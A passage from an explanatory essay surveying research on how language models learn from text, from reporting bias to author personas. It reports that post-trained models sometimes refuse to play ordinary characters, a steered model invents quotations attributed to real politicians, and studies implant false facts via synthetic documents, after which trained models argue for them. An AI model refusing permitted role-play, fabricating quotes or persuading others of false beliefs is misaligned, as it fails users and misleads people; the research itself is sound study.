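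Liu and colleagues caution that the book counts cover only phrases in which the colour comes directly before the object, and that a large model may learn typical colours from longer passages or from the way people use words like "most". Even then, it would be learning them from text.

Without the worked examples, the largest PaLM scored much lower, at 53%. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of nearly 200 other objects, so it must already have had many of the right answers and failed to give them. Without the examples, it was probably predicting what people tend to write after such a sentence, which isn't always true.

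### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Events are harder to test than colours because nobody has a list of how often everything happens. Researchers instead test whether a language model assigns a higher probability to the more plausible of two sentences. The model calculates each sentence's probability from the probabilities of its successive tokens.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models estimated how often common but seldom-mentioned actions happen better than text counts would suggest, but overestimated how often very rare ones do.

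Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, made pairs of sentences with the same words by swapping the participants. Some swaps described an impossible event, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", and others an unlikely one, such as "The boy tutored the nanny". Five models scored the possible event higher than the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs, close to the human score of 100%. They scored the likely event higher than the unlikely one in only 74% to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for people. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but a gap remained even at 30 billion parameters.

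The formula for mentions suggests a reason. If something never happens, its share in the world is zero, and zero times any mention rate is still zero, so there are no true stories about laptops buying teachers. Selective mention distorts only the proportions among things that do happen. For example, it can overstate how often boys tutor their nannies, because that is more worth writing about than a nanny tutoring a boy. Fiction weakens this argument because people also write about things that never happen.

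Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) showed in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that language models are worse at telling possible events from impossible ones than earlier results suggested. They tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on sentences in which the impossible ending fits the topic and the possible one doesn't. In one example, a car gets a parking ticket from either "the explorer", which is unlikely but possible, or "the brake", which is impossible but related to cars. No model did better than chance on such pairs, and some did worse. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Kauf and colleagues couldn't have found this problem with swapped pairs, because both sentences in a pair had the same words and so were equally close to the topic.

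A low score on this test doesn't prove that a model lacks the distinction. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked at the numbers inside the model instead of its output. They used sets of sentences like these:

- probable: chilling a drink using ice
- improbable: chilling a drink using snow
- impossible: chilling a drink using fire
- inconceivable: chilling a drink using yesterday

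For each pair of categories, they ran matching sentences through a model, subtracted one set of internal numbers from the other and averaged the differences. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that separates, say, probable events from impossible ones. They then used the direction to sort new sentences from other datasets, including misleading pairs from the same collection that Michaelov and colleagues had drawn on. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions sorted the sentences at least as well as the sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better. The distinction between improbable and impossible events was the last to appear during training.

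These two results are compatible because the probability a model gives a sentence is an estimate of how likely someone is to write it, which depends on topic and interest as well as on what can happen. A model can therefore show reporting bias in what it writes while its internal representations of the world are more accurate. How much the model uses those representations is less certain, since Lepori and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that the directions affect what it writes.

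### What pictures add

Most leading models now train on images as well as text, and a picture of a banana shows its colour whether or not anyone thought to mention it. But the captions have their own reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION, a collection of about 2 billion captioned web images, for four kinds of information and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 0.1% of captions describe where one thing is relative to another, 1.7% give a count, 0.1% mention something absent and 0.2% place the scene before or after some event. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

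Models trained only on LAION did badly at matching pictures to captions of these kinds. The largest model chose the right position 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It chose the right caption with "not" in it 13% of the time, well below chance, because such models tend to ignore the "not". Kamath and colleagues compared 32 models and found that more data and parameters improved counting slowly and did very little for the other three skills. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either, so the omissions aren't just a habit of English speakers.

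Models got better at colour with scale, but mostly not at these skills. Kamath and colleagues suggest that colours are easy because they combine in a regular way. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, whereas a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam.

Asking people for the missing information did help. The researchers asked paid volunteers to write captions for 100 photographs. Under ordinary instructions, 2 of the 100 captions mentioned something absent and 2 referred to an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for such details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. This is good evidence that people had left these details out because nobody needed them, not because they are hard to put into words.

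The newest models in the study are from 2024. One of them, OpenAI's o1, already scored 98% on position, 97% on time and 88% on counting, but only 65% on negation. OpenAI hasn't published what o1 trained on, so we can't tell from the scores whether it did well despite the gaps in ordinary captions or because its training data filled them.

Pictures can also mislead a model about what is normal. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured photographs of everyday objects and asked models what colour those objects usually are. For example, they showed a model a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are. Three models with about 7 billion parameters gave the usual colour only 38% to 47% of the time. They scored 84% to 87% with ordinary photographs, but those photographs also showed the answer. When the researchers read off a provisional answer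 at each stage of one model's processing, the usual colour often emerged first and then gave way to the colour in the picture, so the model had the general fact but answered from the picture.

### Maps and calendars from text

Language models learn some facts surprisingly well even though text mentions facts selectively. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama-2, a text-only model, and recorded its internal numbers for each name. They fitted a linear formula, called a *probe*, to turn those numbers into latitude and longitude, and tested it on places they hadn't used to fit it. They did the same for dates, using historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines.

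The table gives R² for the largest version, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.89 |
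| Publication date of news headlines | 0.75 |

Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out when they fitted the probe, to test whether the model has only a label for each country and the probe itself learned where the countries are. The probe's errors for the omitted countries more than doubled but stayed far below chance, and it tended to put those countries in the right direction from the others, though not in exactly the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model itself has something like a map.

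The map is also best for places that people write about. The worldwide list included only places whose Wikipedia articles had received at least 5,000 views in three years, while the New York list included schools, churches and public housing that few outsiders have heard of. Their obscurity probably explains New York's low score.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how a map can get into a model. They start from how often two words appear near each other. For words such as the names of months, they find that this is approximately

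P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

where P(i) is how common word i is, and C depends only on how far apart the two months are in the year. "March" and "April" therefore turn up together more than their individual frequencies would predict, by about the same factor as "September" and "October". The researchers prove that a simple model that learns from such counts will arrange the months in a circle and the years along a curve, and they find the same shapes in large language models.

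This helps explain why selective mention causes so little distortion here. If people write about December twice as often as about other months, P(December) doubles, and so does the frequency of every pair that includes it. The factor C, which encodes the calendar, hardly changes. The banana example is different because the bias applies to the pair itself, since writers overuse "green" before "banana" but not in general.

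Karkada and colleagues also removed every case of two months appearing together from the Wikipedia counts. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The use of many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", varies with the season, and how often each month appeared with those words was enough to reconstruct the calendar.

According to *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), language models arrange colours partly by how similar they look to people. The match is best in the middle layers and weaker in the later ones, which must produce the next word. As with impossible events, the model's internal representation is closer to the world than its output is.

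### Which facts survive

Text best conveys the facts that people rely on while writing about something else. In Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person has two legs, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass usually breaks, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. People rely on such facts even when they disagree. The activist who blames the council for the flood and the councillor who defends it both write as if the Harl runs through the town and water flows downhill.

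Locations and dates have a further advantage, because reference works state many of them outright and thousands of other sentences are consistent with them. Facts about objects and places that hardly anyone writes about have neither advantage, however large the model is.

Text is most likely to misrepresent how often things happen. It often shows that an event is possible, but how frequently the event appears depends partly on how much people like to write about it. A model can still learn that motorcycles crash more often per mile than planes do if it has trained on accident statistics, which include crashes that nobody wrote about. Most of daily life has no such statistics. For example, nobody publishes the number of neighbours who got on well last year, and people write far more about the ones who didn't.

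## How predicting text makes a model represent its authors

A language model can predict text better if it works out who is writing. Of the four people who wrote about the Harl flood, only the activist was likely to write that the council "starved" the flood defences. An attribution such as "the council said" sometimes identifies the source, but most text has no label for the writer's job, politics or century, so a model has to infer them from the words. If models do this, they could pick up a viewpoint even from text that expresses no opinion, which would support the strong thesis that no corpus is neutral.

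### A sum over possible authors

Suppose that many authors wrote a corpus, and call any one of them a. The probability of the next token is then

p(next | context) = sum over all authors a of p(a | context) × p(next | context, a)

The vertical bar means "given". The term p(a | context) is the probability that author a wrote the text so far, judging only by its words. The term p(next | context, a) is the probability that this author would write that token next. The formula multiplies these two probabilities for each author and adds the results. An "author" can be one person or a kind of person, such as engineers.

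In an invented example, engineers and activists each write half of a corpus about floods. After the words "The town flooded because of", engineers write "cuts" 2% of the time and activists 40% of the time.

| Text before the sentence | Weight on engineers | Weight on activists | Probability of "cuts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 21% |
| A gauge reading | 95% | 5% | 3.9% |
| "Shame on this council." | 5% | 95% | 38.1% |

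The first prediction, a 21% chance of "cuts", is an average that matches no author in the example. If the model happens to pick "cuts" when it writes, that word joins the context and makes the author 20 times as likely to be an activist as an engineer, so the rest of the text will probably read like an activist's.

By Bayes' rule, p(a | context) is proportional to p(a) × p(context | a), where p(a) is the author's share of the corpus. This is one way the make-up of a corpus affects a model's answers. A short question with few clues leaves p(a | context) close to p(a), so the answer will tend to sound like the most common kinds of writer. A long and distinctive context can make the answer sound like a rare kind.

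The way training scores predictions pushes a model towards this mixture. Each token's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given context in the corpus, and those frequencies combine the word choices of everyone who might have written that context.

The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds for any corpus and any way of grouping its authors, but it doesn't prove that a model computes anything about authors. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes two possible explanations for why the word "bar" early in a story still matters many sentences later. Either the word itself stays relevant, or the document has a hidden context that changes the probabilities of all its words. Researchers have to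 examine models' internal workings to find out whether they form something like a hidden author.

### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer an approximate version of the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote the context, and that this inference then affects what the models write.

Andreas's simplest test used an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including contradictions. Each article had one author and listed ten statements that author believed. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, with each type equally likely, and trained a small network on them without author labels.

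The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the network mostly didn't mix different authors' beliefs within an article. Of the articles it wrote, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believes both. Andreas then fitted a linear probe to the network's internal numbers at the fifth token of each article, and the probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time and text that only an author who believes both would write the rest of the time.

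A simplified version shows how quickly the evidence builds up. Suppose A and B each contain ten statements, with none in common, and authors pick statements at random, with repeats allowed. An A author always makes an A statement, and an author who believes both makes one half the time. A single A statement rules out a B author and makes an A author twice as likely as one who believes both, and each further A statement doubles those odds.

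| A statements in a row | Odds of an A author over a believe-both author | Probability of an A author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

Even a perfect reader would be right only 97.9% of the time after five statements, because one in sixteen believe-both authors would by chance have picked all five from the same side. If each token in Andreas's articles is one statement, his network had extracted nearly all the available information about the author.

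This clearly demonstrates what could happen, but real authors don't list their beliefs at random, and their beliefs don't fall into two tidy sets. Product reviews are a more natural case, since reviewers disagree with one another but each review is usually consistent. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

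Andreas concludes that if a model's corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have one belief about a disputed claim. It has a belief only on behalf of the author it is currently imitating.

### Truthful people as a type of author

If a model only imitates authors, it is unclear how it could distinguish a true claim from a popular false one. Andreas discusses results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts had any information about the questions, so the model must have had some correct answers that it didn't normally give.

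Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model can group sources that tend to be right into a *persona*, a type of author it has learned to imitate. No single source is right about everything, but these sources may resemble one another, for example in how formally they write. When the context suggests a truthful persona, the model gives the answer that these sources would give, even on a subject where few of them appeared in its training text.

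The researchers tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Before the model had written any of its answer, a probe could use its internal numbers for the question to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's score was only about 65%, but this was better than guessing, and it rose as the model processed more of the question. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on true or false answers and asked it about unrelated topics. The table shows how many answers they themselves judged truthful.

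| Fine-tuning data | New TruthfulQA questions | Another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| General trivia | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Search-engine questions | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The learned falsehood clearly spread to the second set of questions, but the learned truthfulness may not have, since the five-point gain is within the margin of error. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often correct. Part of the large gain in the first column may therefore come from a habit of disagreeing with the question.

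A second experiment in the paper tests the cause more directly, because the researchers wrote the whole corpus. It consisted of equations by named authors in which each symbol had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The model then predicted that a new author who had been right about three symbols would also be right about the fourth. In another version, each of the main authors was right about a different half of the symbols. The same correct equations were available, but the model learned no general pattern and predicted false answers from the most truthful of the new authors.

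When Joshi and colleagues examined the first model, they could read both the true and the false answer from its internal numbers, whichever author it was imitating. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the author. That would explain why a little fine-tuning can change a model's truthfulness so much, since it only has to change which answer the model selects. But this model had only four layers, and because the corpus named every author, it never had to identify one by style.

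If the persona account is right, a model's ability to tell true statements from false ones depends partly on truthful people writing in similar ways. That ability would be fragile, because a model that relied on style could fail to distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. The quality filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt failed to make this distinction.

### What post-training does to the mixture

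*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) applies the mixture formula to conversation. It replaces the author with the speaker's state, which includes identity, emotions, beliefs and goals. The paper calls a base model a "persona mixture model" because the model spreads its predictions over everyone who might plausibly be speaking, a range that narrows with each new message.

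Post-training changes the weights. Developers want an assistant that answers in the same voice whoever is asking, so according to Kang and colleagues, the personality in the formula no longer depends much on the context, and only things like the current goal still vary. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as choosing a character. In this view, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

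Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions by having each one write a human speaker's next message. On Reddit threads and two collections of chatbot conversations, the base models' messages were nearly indistinguishable as a group from the human ones, scoring 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The post-trained versions scored much lower. In one travel-planning conversation, the other party asked "how are you doing today?" The real person and both models replied that they were fine, but the post-trained model immediately added a request for outdoor seating and COVID precautions.

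The base models continued the conversation, while the post-trained models were told to play the user, and some of the gap may come from that instruction. One post-trained model, Qwen2.5-14B, matched people better than its base version did in how often it made requests, gave information and so on.

A post-trained model still represents authors other than the assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had one such model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, play 23 characters and asked each whether it had written various texts. Each character was more likely than any of the others to claim its own writing, with an average probability of 0.78.

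### Political viewpoints inside real models

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for representations of political perspective in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They asked each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, and recorded the activity of its *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. They then fitted a linear probe to each head to predict the politician's score on a liberal-to-conservative scale, which political scientists calculate from voting records. For politicians left out of the fitting, the best probes' rankings had a correlation of about 0.85 with the rankings by actual score, compared with 0.15 when the scores were randomly shuffled.

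The prompts contained little except a name, so the models might have memorised where each politician stands. To check, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant. The probes evidently relied on something more general than a list of politicians, though the models might also have memorised the reputations of well-known outlets such as Fox News.

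They also tested whether the models use this information. They pushed a model's internal numbers along the direction the probes had found while it wrote about abortion, immigration and seven other issues. Pushing towards the conservative end generally produced more conservative essays. The correlation between the size of the push and the essay's slant was 0.61 in one model and about 0.4 in the other two, so the direction has a real but limited effect.

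Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used politicians' writing instead of their names, which is closer to inferring an author. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model was right 64.4% of the time when asked which party a tweet came from. A probe on the model's internal numbers would rate a Republican tweet as more Republican than a Democratic one about 94% of the time. These scores measure different things, and many tweets aren't political, but Tam reasonably concludes that the model encodes more about an author's party than its answers show.

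Pushing the model along this direction changed its opinions and also led it to cite authorities that the matching side would cite. In a sentence about a $15 minimum wage, it referred to a study by the Economic Policy Institute when pushed left and to one by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, when pushed right. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians and doctors, usually people on the matching side. Its answers to some prompts with no obvious politics changed too. It recommended moving to Austin or Portland when pushed left and to Oklahoma City or Omaha when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no political change.

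The method was less successful at removing viewpoint. With the partisan direction deleted, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions or return later in processing. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that one direction is enough. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, they separated economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions and found that in Llama 3 8B the "right-wing" idea of free markets partly overlapped with the "left-wing" idea of civil liberty.

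Tam also argues that models infer their users' politics and reflect them back. Her experiments don't test this, because she set the direction by hand and never compared users with different politics.

Adopting a viewpoint may change how a model's representations relate to each other, rather than only add a direction to an otherwise unchanged model. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told eight models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and examined how this affected the internal representations of about 9,500 common words. They placed each word on a scale from liberal to conservative and on another from bad to good. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two scales were unrelated without an instruction, with a correlation of 0.02. Words nearer the liberal end were also nearer the good end under the liberal instruction, with a correlation of 0.75, while under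 the conservative instruction it was words nearer the conservative end, with a correlation of 0.79.

Other concepts moved too. For the conservative persona, "hard" was closer to "good" and "strong" than for the liberal one. Kozlowski and colleagues compared these changes with the differences between two simple word models, one trained on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones. The average correlation was 0.64. A one-sentence instruction therefore rearranged the model's concepts much as training it only on one side's writing would have. This is good evidence that large models learn the outlooks of different groups separately and can switch between them.

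The instruction also affected what the model appeared to represent as true. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes to recognise true statements, using only uncontroversial facts and no persona. The probes remained accurate on such facts under either persona, with one partial exception. But on disputed topics such as election integrity and climate change, the conservative persona made the probes classify most liberal claims as false.

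Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less change for historical characters. They had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Darwin and tested it on false claims that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an ether. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character made the model speak convincingly as the person, but the probes' scores for these claims rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The probes did score falsehoods that the character would have believed as closer to true than falsehoods the character would have rejected.

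The two studies used different probes and personas, but together their results suggest that taking on a viewpoint changes a model's representation of disputed claims far more than of settled ones. This is consistent with the mixture formula, because liberals and conservatives in the corpus disagree about elections, but nearly all modern writers agree that there is no ether.

### Old names for birds

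In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on text that contained no opinions. Each example paired a request for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The fine-tuned model then answered questions on quite different subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and builds on it.

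The author formula offers a natural explanation. Hardly anyone today would use these names, so training on them increased the weight on authors from Audubon's time, who also said different things about other subjects than modern authors do. The result supports the strong thesis's claim about wording, because every answer was a plain name for a real bird, and the choice of name was enough to convey a period and its outlook.

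Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in models whose parameters are public. Clarke and colleagues saw the same in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b. They fine-tuned the models on 600 examples in which each request for an old bird name began with the name "Michael". Afterward, at most 10% of the models' answers sounded like the nineteenth century, even when the question mentioned Michael.

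They then added 20,000 examples in which other users asked for a bird and received names from the same book that are still current. Although the added names were all modern, the share of nineteenth-century answers to questions mentioning Michael rose to 71.9% in Qwen and 77.3% in Gemma, and stayed low for everyone else. Training on modern names alone had almost no effect.

Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When every example has both a request for a bird and the name Michael, either could account for the old-fashioned answers, and training tends to link the answers to the request. The modern examples have the request without the old-fashioned answers, so only the name can account for those answers. The idea that models infer authors isn't enough to predict this, because the feature a model associates with the author can depend on what else is in the dataset.

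Other work has begun to measure how far a fine-tuned persona spreads. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a model shows a persona on the subject it was trained on with how often it does so on new subjects. It reports that the two rates are related by a regular curve, which often holds across model families. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), what a model learns under one instruction spreads more widely if earlier training has brought the persona for that instruction closer to the model's default persona.

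A model sometimes seems to learn the style of its training text without fully adopting the beliefs in it. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a very small model on old astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model's prose changed, but the share of its continuations that put the Earth at the centre fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. In a larger model, that share rose from about 8% to about 15%, while premodern styles of explanation rose from 31% to 65%.

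### Where the author falls apart

If the formula describes what models do, a model's representation of the author should become more definite as the text gets longer, and anything the text hasn't settled should remain open. Guessing games support the second prediction. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), models had to keep a secret number or thing in mind while somebody tried to guess it. Most models changed their secret at least once in every game, doing so on 17% to more than 50% of turns, often without visibly contradicting themselves. Unlike a person, who can remember the number they thought of, a model that hasn't written its secret down has only the conversation to go on, and many different secrets fit the same conversation.

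The same reasoning applies to some apparent failures of role-play. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) had models introduce themselves three times as the same character and measured how consistent their language was, in features such as hedging and the use of "I". Three models averaged between 0.33 and 0.51, where 1 would be complete consistency. But Kang and colleagues point out that a short description fits many people, and they recommend using a long life story to specify one person. With a short description, two introductions can differ because the model has portrayed two people who both match it.

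Other failures are harder to reconcile with the account. Andreas opens his paper with a GPT-3 passage whose narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her, a contradiction no coherent author would write. Sturgeon and colleagues found that characters abandon their beliefs easily. When they wrote a historical belief into a fine-tuned model's side of the conversation and then objected that many experts disagree, the model stood by the belief only 14% of the time. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on descriptions of itself in character, raised this to 62%. Part of the problem may be the Assistant persona, which persists beneath the character and readily accepts correction. Post-training can also stop models from playing kinds of authors who certainly exist.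 Some models in *The Chameleon's Limit* refused to play characters such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant on the grounds that the combination was contradictory.

Ignorance is especially difficult for a model to imitate, much more so than style. Kang and colleagues report that both base and post-trained models struggle to "unknow" facts that a particular speaker wouldn't have, and make fewer mistakes than real people do. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that when someone asks GPT-6 for a text from 1884, an automatic judge usually dates the result to within four years. It also notes that even pretraining on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give a model a coherent historical viewpoint. To imitate an author writing in 1884, a model has to reproduce the author's ignorance of what would happen in 1885 as well as the prose.

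## What training does with "according to" and "this is false"

A sentence such as "Activists said the council had starved the flood defences" could teach a model that the activists made this charge, or that the charge is true. A careful reader remembers that the activists said it and decides separately whether to believe it. Models could in principle do the same, since they form some representation of who is writing. But pretraining only rewards a model for predicting the words, and a model that has learned either lesson can predict this sentence equally well.

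### Reading a claim and learning it

When the sentence is in the prompt, the words "activists said" are still there while the model writes its answer. In training, a document slightly changes the model's parameters and is no longer available when the model answers, so the attribution survives only if that change preserved it.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the two routes by giving 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For the training route, they had another language model write 40,000 documents per fact, such as news articles and textbook pages, all written as if the fact were true. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For the prompt route, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and kept the most effective. "Belief" in this kind of work means only that a model behaves as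 if a claim were true.

At first, both routes generally led models to use the false facts in test tasks, except for the most blatant falsehoods. One false fact was that bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake, when the usual figure is 350°F, and the tests included writing software for a smart oven.

When the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, belief fell substantially in the prompted models and only slightly in the trained ones. In debates with a second model, the trained models often tried to persuade it of the false claim. Longer reasoning didn't help them reject the claim either. Their belief stayed fragile only when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors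 in a text.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts into a labelled field of the prompt for Qwen3-8B. When the ordinary model went along with such a fact, it nearly always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. They also used a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into words. Words like "false" and "wrong" came up strongly when the ordinary model processed a false fact from its prompt, but only weakly when a model fine-tuned on that fact did.

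The internal evidence is mixed, though, and the behavioural difference is better supported. When Slocum and colleagues applied standard truth probes to their much larger model, the probes also mostly classified false facts from the prompt as true.

Training can also remove the model's habit of citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on documents about 10,000 false facts, each preceded by a prompt stating its fact. They then tested the model with new false facts in the prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The belief was weaker than one learned from thousands of documents on a single fact, and the model dropped it more often when a user objected.

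### Documents that call themselves false

*Negation Neglect*, a paper from May 2026, tested what a model learns from documents that present a fabricated claim along with warnings that it is false. Fine-tuning on these documents raised belief in the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%. Fine-tuning on documents without the warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

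The way training scores a document helps to explain how this can happen. For a document that consists of a warning followed by a claim, the penalty is

penalty = −log p(warning) − log p(claim | warning)

Training lowers the second term by making the claim more probable after the warning. Neither term depends on what the model would write without the warning, so the model gets the same score whether it learns the cautious lesson, "documents with this warning blame the council", or simply "the council is to blame". Which one it learns depends on which change to the parameters is easier to make. Judging by these numbers, the second is usually easier.

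The apparent credibility of a document's sources has had little effect either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their training documents to mention real and respected people and institutions, invented ones, or none. These changes didn't affect how strongly the models came to believe the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but that rewrite changed much more of the text, so the cause is hard to isolate.

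### When a source's record makes a difference

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) found that a model absorbs more from a source that has proved reliable.

The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with meaningless aliases. They also wrote "definitions" stating which alias stood for whom. Each definition began with one of two tags that served as the names of two sources. The tags were random six-character strings, so a model could not have learned anything about either source beforehand. The researchers then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

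| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| Stage 1, questions and answers | xyz was a queen, which fits | abc lived in the UK, which doesn't fit |
| Stage 2, definition only | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Test after stage 2 | answers about bgn fit Darwin more often | answers about qwe fit Curie less often |

The second stage contained no questions, and nothing in it showed whether the new definitions were right, so the model could only have learned the difference from how reliable each tag had been in the first stage. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions with fresh tags and aliases. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. When the researchers made the tags uninformative in the first stage, the model stopped distinguishing between them. When a tag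 was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it so heavily that it absorbed the reliable source's occasional errors better than the unreliable source's occasional truths.

Contrary to the other results, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the difference disappeared when they merged the two training stages.

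The most useful evidence about what a model stores comes from a side experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. While the model answered questions about an alias, they tried to use probes to tell from its internal numbers which tag the alias's definition had carried. With the standard word order, the probes failed. Apparently, the model's experience with the tags had changed how strongly it absorbed the claims in the first place, and it wasn't remembering an unreliable source and discounting the claim when it answered. The researchers found some support for one mechanism, in which learning a reliable-tag definition also improves the matching answers because, after stage 1, the two call for parameter changes in more similar directions.

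They also replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and trained on the second stage alone. Questions about whom an alias stood for showed that the model had absorbed the "is" statements better. On questions about that person's life, such as which country they lived in, the choice of "is" or "is not" made no difference, so even a negation right next to the claim had only a partial effect.

### How both results can hold

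In the first stage of the tag experiment, believing the unreliable source made the model worse at predicting the answers that came with it, so training discouraged that belief. In *Negation Neglect*, believing a claim despite the warnings doesn't hurt the model's predictions unless other training text depends on the claim being false. Even so, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model still absorbed something from the unreliable source, though less than from the reliable one, and its answers in stage 1 were slightly worse than if it had never read the false definitions.

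*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) credits a second group, Berglund and colleagues, with a similar finding in 2023, and suggests that the model treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis that would explain other training data. But there is little evidence that these findings carry over to natural text. All the experiments used artificial data, and the test with respected institutions, which was closer to ordinary prose, found no strong effect. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark on which models do poorly, mentions as one obstacle that models rarely see several documents on the same subject together during training. One proposed remedy is to label documents with their source.

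If a source's record matters only where other text can confirm or contradict it, that record will help a model more with factual claims than with value judgments. A corpus with council budgets and gauge readings gives a model some reason to discount an activist who gets the figures wrong. But no later text can disprove the activist's view that a decent council would have prioritized flood walls over a new town hall, so the model has no comparable reason to discount it.

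### Scattered mistakes and organised ones

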